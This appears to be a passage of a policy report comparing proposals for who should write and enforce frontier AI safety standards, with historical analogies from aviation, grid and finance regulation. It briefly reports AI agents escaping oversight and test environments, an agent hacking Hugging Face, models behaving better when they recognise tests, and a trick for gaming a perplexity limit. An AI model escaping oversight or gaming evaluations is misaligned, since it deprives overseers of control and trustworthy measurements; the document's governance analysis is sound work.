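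At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The pathogen model would then stay off the market until the body was satisfied. In practice this would be a licence, which Krishnan had ruled out earlier that month. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

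ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's published framework and revise them in regular cycles. Developers, CAISI and independent researchers would supply evidence, but only the regulator would decide what the standards require. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of the others. No revision could reduce the public's protection, although the regulator could drop a technical requirement that advances in safety had made unnecessary. The rule against reducing protection would be hard to apply because there is no agreed measure of how much protection a given test provides.

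ARI separates whether a company follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough. Government-licensed private checkers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), could eventually help answer the first question, but only the government could answer the second. In the pathogen case, federal examiners would compare the model's safeguards with the national minimum. If the danger was imminent and the standards had not anticipated it, a senior official could order a halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

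The IVOs would come in gradually. Government examiners would work alone at first, then alongside an IVO chosen by the developer. In the last phase, two IVOs would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government, while federal examiners kept a share of the work. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, which would also cap the share of an IVO's income that could come from one company. ARI says its plan would work even if no good IVOs appeared. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

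Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released their own draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It would have licensed IVOs check the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The last row of the table combines the House drafts with a Senate draft from September.

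| Plan | Who writes the standards | Who can overrule the writers | Who tests, and who pays | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | Its director reports to a cabinet member | CAISI before release, with federal money; certified assessors and yearly auditors as well | CAISI recommends changes; the company decides and publishes its response |
| Anthropic | Each developer, in its own framework | An agency, but only after the fact | The developer and an outside evaluator, possibly paid from a pooled or public fund | Options include fines, a ban on new models and limits on existing ones |
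| Google | The industry-funded FARO; developers until it has standards | A federal agency, by veto | Private auditors, once a year; industry pays for the FARO | The company can correct problems before the confidential report is final |
| Hassabis | A standards body, mostly with industry money | A federal supervisor | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nothing binding at first; later, no release in the United States |
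| ARI | A federal regulator | Congress and the courts | Federal examiners, later with IVOs; developers' fees go through a public fund | Penalties, and emergency halts that need a court's approval to continue |
| Drafts in Congress | Developers write risk frameworks; Congress sets the duties | Congress | Licensed IVOs or other independent auditors | Under the Senate draft, the government could block an unsafe model |

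### Expertise and authorship

Both sides accept that the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) therefore want the rules written by a body those people would join. A FARO could pay market salaries, which a federal agency usually cannot, and its staff could get security clearances. It might also write rules faster. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. A year earlier the Examiner had published a call to abolish FINRA and similar bodies as "an administrative state inside the administrative state", so some conservatives who dislike SROs were at least willing to consider one for AI.

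The argument from pay is weaker than it looks, because Congress can change what an agency pays. OpenAI wants special hiring rules for CAISI, and ARI suggests borrowing the pay rules of a national laboratory. Pay under such rules might still be lower than at an AI company, but a testing agency needs only enough experts to recognise a bad test. ARI thinks the government can keep that expertise and would be constrained instead by the number of examinations. The argument from speed depends on which body writes the standards, since NERC has sometimes taken years to agree on a text.

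Opponents accept that developers should be consulted but don't want them to write the standards, because, as ARI puts it, "input is different from authorship." Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, made the same demand in a letter to the Senate on September 16, which ARI (2026) signed and published. They asked that the law let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further than Congress.

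The signatories pointed to that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight, and to whistleblowers' accounts. Their main argument is that a developer gains time and money from an easy test, so its advice on how hard the test should be is suspect even when its facts are right. A law can make developers hand over what they know without giving them a vote on the standards. Public opinion also leans towards regulation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites a figure that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if this slows progress. But that figure does not show whom they would trust to write the standards, and the article used it to argue for an SRO.

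The letter does not address a weakness of government authorship. An agency that does not understand the models may write bad standards or copy the companies' drafts, much as the offshore drilling regulator relied on API's language.

In practice, the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. If the supervisor of an SRO can rewrite its rules, the government has final control over them. If a regulator bases its minimum on what developers have already shown to be possible, their knowledge shapes the standard. The two sides differ more in what happens when the government does nothing, because it is short of staff or its leaders have lost interest. With an SRO, the text drafted by the industry's own body stays in force. Under ARI's plan, the last federal minimum does. Under OpenAI's, an untested model goes on sale. A design that depends on an alert supervisor is riskier in a year when the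 administration could not settle on a policy.

### Middle positions

A standards board independent of both the companies and the government would partly avoid the choice between the two. Gadinis proposes one modelled on the international accounting board, with separate auditors to check the companies. Under a similar plan sketched by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, independent technical organisations would write and regularly update the tests, and accredited evaluators would apply them before and after release. Such a board could not easily favour one company, and it would carry less legal risk than a FINRA for AI. Its members would still need protection from politicians, as the American accounting board's retreats show.

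A private institute could also write test specifications using only government grants and donations from foundations with no stake in AI companies. Developers could comment and supply data, but they could not threaten to cut off its funds. The difficulty is cost. INPO's budget in 2010 was roughly $250,000 per employee, and people who can test frontier models cost more and need expensive computers. Hassabis expects to rely on industry money for this reason. Writing specifications is cheaper than testing models, though, so an institute could write them with outside money and leave the testing to someone else. Another option is a compulsory fee on developers, like the one that funds the accounting board.

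Others think all these designs are too narrow. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue for a new expert agency. By "regulatory debt" they mean the problems caused by governing new technologies with laws written for other purposes and industries. AI companies depend on data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, markets that the government never properly regulated. Putting AI under the SEC, which Congress created to police the sale of securities, would be a good example of what they object to. But a new agency might take years to build, and the companies will release many models in that time.

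### The FINRA plan's five months

The FINRA idea reached the White House within months. Lawfare published the proposal in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Hassabis told Axios in July that the new body should be running before the end of the year. A few days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all praised Hassabis's version. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also names Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, as a supporter.

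The Treasury's body would answer to the SEC, industry would fund it, and both technology and financial companies would help set its standards. The plan did not specify which tests the body would run or what the SEC would do. Fortune (2026) says the SEC was chosen because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. This is too strong, since Congress gave FERC a similar role over NERC. The SEC's existing authority also concerns securities markets. The president could set up a voluntary body by order, but making AI companies join it and obey its rules would probably take an act of Congress. On July 23, three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the design choices at that stage would decide whether the body worked.

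In August the administration circulated a draft executive order to create the SRO. The order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Some people in the president's circle also wanted no such body. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, told CBS in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a similar argument on television that weekend, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*.

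According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks thinks that product liability, which lets people sue over harmful products, should discipline AI companies in place of an approval system. Lawsuits need no standards committee and give companies a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed. But they come after the harm, and a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Courts would also have to decide what a careful developer should have done, and they would probably look at what the leading companies do. The industry's habits would then shape the standard without a committee, a vote or a public draft. The European Union's new strict product-liability rules, which start on December 9, apply alongside the AI Act, not in place of it.

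### Congress and the charge of capture

House Democrats, labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the Great American AI Act within hours of its release. A main grievance was its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. A safety group objected instead that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

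On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan tried again with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the first. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, was also an original sponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the largest developers would have to publish information about their models, keep risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, while smaller ones would have lighter duties. The bill would set uniform national requirements for these documents and audits. Like the state laws and Google's interim stage, it would leave developers to write their own frameworks.

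Supporters wanted the House to act quickly. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, the day of the coalition's letter, Trahan and Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*), though the Speaker had just said that safety was the companies' job.

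*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft by Senate negotiators would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The power to block models would be much stronger than anything OpenAI had offered. But a duty of care only requires a company to behave reasonably, so somebody would still have to write down what reasonable testing involves. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then published six principles to guide Congress and the executive branch. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure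 Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents them as covering catastrophic risks and other harms. Cantwell wanted federal testing, but her principles do not settle who would write the tests.

In October the argument turned to a draft bill that Sacks described as "Anthropic-written". He complained that it would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and so would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection has some force, because start-ups will reach a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, and both Google and ARI start with one ten times higher. But in Anthropic's June plan the threshold applied only to companies that also met the test of revenue or research spending, which would exempt nearly every start-up. Whether Sacks was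 right depends on whether the bill kept that test.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outline goes further than Anthropic's June plan, which dealt mainly with released models. It also makes the standards harder to write, because officials would have to judge a model's danger before the company had finished making it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Anthropic had already adopted some of the measures voluntarily and that the proposals were received coolly outside the company.

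Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". A company that asks for rules it already follows deserves suspicion, because its rivals would have to change more than it would. A company near the front may also gain from any rule that preserves its lead by slowing everyone. But in the oil and accounting cases, the evidence of capture was specific, such as a weaker text or a delay that the regulated firms had won. Amodei's outline would restrict Anthropic's own training and let the government overrule the company, and in making his charge Sacks did not identify a clause that would help Anthropic without making anyone safer. A bill drafted by one company could easily contain such a clause, so Congress has good reason to have somebody else write the text.

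By early December the administration had not created the FINRA-style body that Hassabis had hoped would be running by the end of the year, and Congress had not passed any of these bills. American developers continue to write their own safety frameworks under state laws, and the federal review of new models has no published standard.

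## Which features carry over to frontier AI

The table compares ten of the arrangements described so far, including the two European ones for AI.

| Case | Who drafts | Who can overrule | Who pays | Who may read the text | Time to a new standard | What prompted reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys (ASTM) | Committee of makers and other interests | CPSC, within 90 days | Members and buyers | Anyone, online | 180 days from notice to legal force | Toy recalls in 2007 |
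| Aircraft software (RTCA, EUROCAE) | Mostly industry engineers, with regulators' specialists | FAA and EASA | Members and buyers | Buyers | Over six years; over seven for machine learning, still unfinished | Crashes, most recently of the 737 MAX |
| Offshore drilling (API) | Trade association's committees | The regulator, by not citing the text or by adding rules | Oil companies and buyers | Buyers; others with difficulty | About two years, then 17 to become binding | Deepwater Horizon |
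| Nuclear plants (INPO) | INPO's staff, under a board of utility executives | Nobody directly; the NRC has its own rules | Utilities, per reactor | Mostly members | Not public | Three Mile Island |
| Power grid (NERC) | Utility engineers, then an industry vote | FERC, which can reject or order a text but not write one | Electricity users, through a compulsory charge | Anyone | Under three months to over five years | The 2003 blackout |
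| Brokers (FINRA) | FINRA's staff and a board with a public majority | SEC, which can rewrite rules | Brokers, through compulsory fees | Anyone | Varies; the SEC must approve each rule | Lawsuits over its power to expel firms |
| Accounting (FASB) | Seven full-time board members | SEC | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee | Anyone | Three weeks to 11 years | Enron and WorldCom |
| Electrical wiring (NFPA) | Volunteer panels, then a members' vote | States and cities that adopt the code | Members and buyers | Anyone, online | Three-year cycle | 230 recruited votes in 1980 |
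| EU high-risk AI (JTC 21) | Experts sent by national bodies | The Commission, which can also write its own text | Standards bodies, buyers and EU grants | Buyers; anyone on request after citation | Three years and five months | Missed deadlines |
| EU general-purpose AI (code of practice) | 13 appointed experts | The Commission and national governments, by withholding approval | The EU | Anyone | 11 months | None yet |

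Aircraft software, nuclear power and the grid have the best records, though the grid did well mainly when FERC set deadlines. In all three, people who do the work write the technical detail, and a public agency can punish the companies or halt their operations. Investigators also publish reports after serious failures, so the drafters can learn from what went wrong at other companies. Offshore drilling also had expert drafters but did worse, partly because its regulator waited for them. The 737 MAX showed that a regulator's powers are much less effective without enough qualified staff. These few cases differ in many other ways and cannot prove much, but they suggest that the agency reviewing a draft matters at least as much as the people who wrote it.

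The three differ on nearly everything else. INPO keeps its grades secret, while anyone can download a grid standard. Aircraft makers may propose an alternative to DO-178C, but utilities must follow NERC's standards. Each industry usually had something to make up for what might have been a weakness. The NRC's public rules limited the harm from INPO's secrecy, and the FAA's control over new aircraft limited the harm from slow committees. A feature that worked in one of these industries may therefore fail in frontier AI if nothing there makes up for its weakness.

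### How frontier AI differs

Aviation's committees can draw on thousands of outside experts. In frontier AI, a handful of companies employ most of the people who have trained such models and hold nearly all the data about the models. Outsiders can see that data only with the companies' permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for example, provided internal models and non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

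The tests are also becoming less informative. A test is "saturated" when models pass almost all of it, so a better model cannot score noticeably higher. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models do this more often than the company believes.

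New models arrive faster than outsiders can review the old ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5, 16 weeks after the July 15 date of the models it covers. By September 23, METR staff had already assessed a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and thought it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026).

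AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than companies in most industries. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may help someone make one, and a description of how a company speeds up its research can help a rival do the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying it could accelerate other developers.

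AI regulators also have only a few incidents to learn from, such as last summer's escapes from test environments. Some failures go unnoticed when they happen. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in a filter against misuse that Anthropic had missed at the time. Outsiders learned about it because the company disclosed it.

### The dispute over a perplexity limit

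On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a shared measure of progress that could inform safety standards. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually report the logarithm, also called the loss:

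log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower figure means better prediction. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured its models on its own source code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. With natural logarithms, that means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent.

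Developers would each adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure has an advantage over most tests because a model is unlikely to run out of text to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed it as a natural basis for limits.

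Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

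Kaplan also argued that developers could make the figure worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Crudely, a developer could add a final step that moves a fifth of the probability in every prediction to nonsense. The correct token would keep 80 percent of its probability, and the log-perplexity would rise by ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The developer could then remove the step to recover the original model. An inspector would catch that trick, but a change in the training data or method would be harder to recognise as evasion.

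The third drawback is that companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for a rival, but outsiders had already raised some of the same problems. Mowshowitz had pointed out that loss covers only pretraining and that companies' figures are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that scores among 19 models with downloadable weights rose by 6.9 points a year at a constant perplexity, compared with 13.3 a year for the best such models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit on perplexity could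 at most halve the pace of progress.

The exchange took 12 days and produced data that companies rarely share. It also showed that the companies could not settle the dispute themselves, because nobody had the job of deciding who was right and each company would have measured its own models. An independent tester could run the raw models on a hidden text and convert the results to a common scale, as Ivanov did. That would make the results comparable and prevent some of the cheating, but no American agency has a right to see those models.

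### What METR could and could not judge

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low, after the company had called it "very low" earlier in the year. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

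The reviewers could judge Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not tell from a written report whether that monitoring had missed something, and they weren't confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk.

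METR had found similar problems before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had saturated by February, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

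METR had much more access for its November review of the risk from automated research, and could conclude more. It agreed that the danger had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders could check less of the reasoning, however, because Anthropic had removed so much from this assessment. All of these exercises would satisfy a law that simply required "an independent review", so a useful standard would have to specify what reviewers may see and publish.

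### Seven features under these conditions

The best reason to let industry draft standards, subject to a public veto, is that so few people outside the companies know enough to write them. But the agency with the veto has to recognise a weak standard, and METR's experience shows how hard that is when relying on a company's own account. The Frontier Model Forum also reported only six members in 2025, so under a two-thirds rule any three could block a standard. Letting standards take effect unless the agency objects, as with toys, would be dangerous. The agency should have to approve each one by a deadline, and should be able to run the proposed tests on real models before deciding.

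A regulator that can write its own standard doesn't have to keep sending back a bad draft, as FERC did with the cold-weather exemption. Courts have looked favorably on the SEC's use of this power. But a regulator may lack the expertise to write a good standard, as the FAA's own guidance on pilot reactions showed. An AI regulator could hire scientists to keep a short fallback standard up to date, which would take effect if the industry missed its deadline. Companies would then know which standard would apply if they stalled.

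Stable funding protects drafters from individual companies, as the accounting board's fee has done since 2002. Frontier developers could easily afford a similar fee. Splitting a $50 million annual budget among five of them would cost each $10 million, or 1 percent of the research spending at which Anthropic's proposed law would start to apply. But a drafter who needs a company's permission to see its models depends on that company even if somebody else pays. METR took no payment for assessing Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could still review and edit the summary. The fee would therefore have to come with a legal right of access to the models. It would not stop companies from lobbying together, as the banks did against the fair-value rules.

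Balanced seats make it harder for one industry to pack a committee. They have done less to give the public a voice, and NERC's consumer segments, for example, are underfilled. In AI, a consumer representative would also be voting on evidence that only the developers had seen. A small group of paid members with security clearance and access to test results would be better than a large balanced committee whose members have unequal information. The public would also need a way to dismiss members who began to side with the companies, a power it does not have over FASB's appointed board.

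When a standard is free to read, anyone can find a loophole in it, as readers of the grid's cold-weather standard could. But publishing every test question would help developers train models to pass and might help criminals. The solution is to publish the requirement, the threshold and the method, and to keep the questions secret until the tester retires them. METR's agreement with Anthropic has a useful rule for reporting results: METR could disclose that the company had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

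Allowing several acceptable means of compliance suits a field whose tests keep changing, because a regulator need not rewrite the rule when someone invents a better test. In aviation, though, an alternative has to achieve the same safety target. AI has no common measure for showing that two methods are equivalent, so developers would tend to pick the easier one. Each developer could use its own method but also run a common set of tests, and approval could lapse with each major new model. Using a recognised method should not excuse a company from its other duties. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that following AI legislation should not shield developers from liability.

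Independent investigation of incidents is the feature that frontier AI lacks most. The NTSB's reports gave aviation a body of knowledge that no manufacturer controlled. AI has few accidents to investigate, and the companies hold the records. An AI investigator would therefore need reports of near misses, such as Anthropic's broken filter, and the power to demand logs that companies are required to preserve. It could keep names and dangerous details out of its public reports. Some of the NTSB's recommendations took decades to lead to rule changes, so the regulator should have to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date.

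### The case for private consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards are the best realistic option, without claiming they are ideal. They say critics should compare institutions as they really work, because rejecting an arrangement for falling short of an unattainable ideal is what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" fallacy. That is sound, but Mueller and Yoo mostly compare private standards with traditional government regulation, which they explain by the article's limited length. The grid, the accounting board and the EU's code all fall somewhere in between, and private standards could outperform traditional regulation without outperforming these.

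Mueller and Yoo argue that detailed specifications for AI are inevitable, whether they come from legislators, regulators or courts deciding who is liable, so the only question is who should write them. But different people can write different parts. A committee of engineers can work out how to measure a model's help with a pathogen, but how much danger the public should accept is a political decision. Mueller and Yoo reply that a well-designed committee can negotiate over values too. For that to work, the people exposed to the danger would need to take part and have time to read the drafts, and most committees have not achieved this.

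Another premise is that governments choose technical standards badly and that making those standards mandatory spreads the mistakes. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s scheme to let American police read encrypted messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. But in that case the government had chosen a design, and an agency that sets only a goal, as the FAA does, avoids much of that risk. Voluntary rules can also lead to harm, as offshore drilling showed.

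Mueller and Yoo trust the market to pick the better standard. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies compete too. In the 1990s, web developers who were tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force set up a new body, the World Wide Web Consortium. Competition works in these examples because people notice a slow connection and buy something else. An AI developer that chooses a lenient test for dangerous biological knowledge saves money, and any victims are probably not its customers, so competition between standards bodies could reward the most lenient.

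The article also credits private bodies with expertise, speed and reach across borders. The leading AI companies are absent from many formal committees, which weakens the claim about expertise, and JTC 21's delays weaken the claim about speed. The Frontier Model Forum is faster, but partly because it does not need agreement from consumers, rivals outside the group or governments. The claim about reach across borders is the most convincing of the three, as NERC's role in Canada shows.

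Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards are not binding and can fall under industry control, but think that careful design and government support can manage both problems. They may be right, but frontier AI needs support that includes rights of access, steady funding and an agency able to reject a bad standard. A government that provided all this would have built something close to the grid's arrangement, with a competent regulator at its centre.

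### Competing private regulators

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private companies to regulate developers. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcomes. The independent verification organizations (IVOs) in several American proposals are narrower, since they mainly check developers against requirements that others have written.

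Relying on private regulators assumes that a government can define a good outcome even if it cannot write the technical rules. That is plausible for driverless cars, because officials can count deaths per billion miles. With frontier AI, officials cannot count the AI-assisted pandemics that a regulator prevented, so they would have to judge private regulators by test results. They would soon face the same dispute over which tests are meaningful.

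Clark and Hadfield also expect a market to draw money and talent into new methods of oversight, but frontier AI may have too few customers. If, to keep private regulators independent, no client could provide more than a quarter of a regulator's income, each regulator would need at least four clients. If six developers each hired one regulator, the market could support only one regulator, which would leave no competition. Developers could hire several regulators each, or regulators could take clients from other industries, though taking outside clients would make them less specialised.

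Competition among private regulators may not improve quality, because the developers who choose them may want approval more than scrutiny. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and rechecked. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. The same changes could work for AI, but developers would no longer choose their regulator, so private regulators would have to compete for the government's approval instead.

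The government would also have to supervise the private regulators, which the plan treats as easier than supervising developers directly. It would need to hire fewer specialists, but officials would still have to know when a regulator was being too lenient. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the companies whose securities they rated, gave top grades to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 crisis. Mortgage defaults eventually exposed those bad ratings, but a lenient AI regulator might go years without a visible failure. If only two or three firms held licences, revoking one could leave some developers with no regulator. Government examiners could find leniency sooner by repeating a sample of the tests, and could take over from a firm that lost its licence, as long as the government had kept enough examiners.
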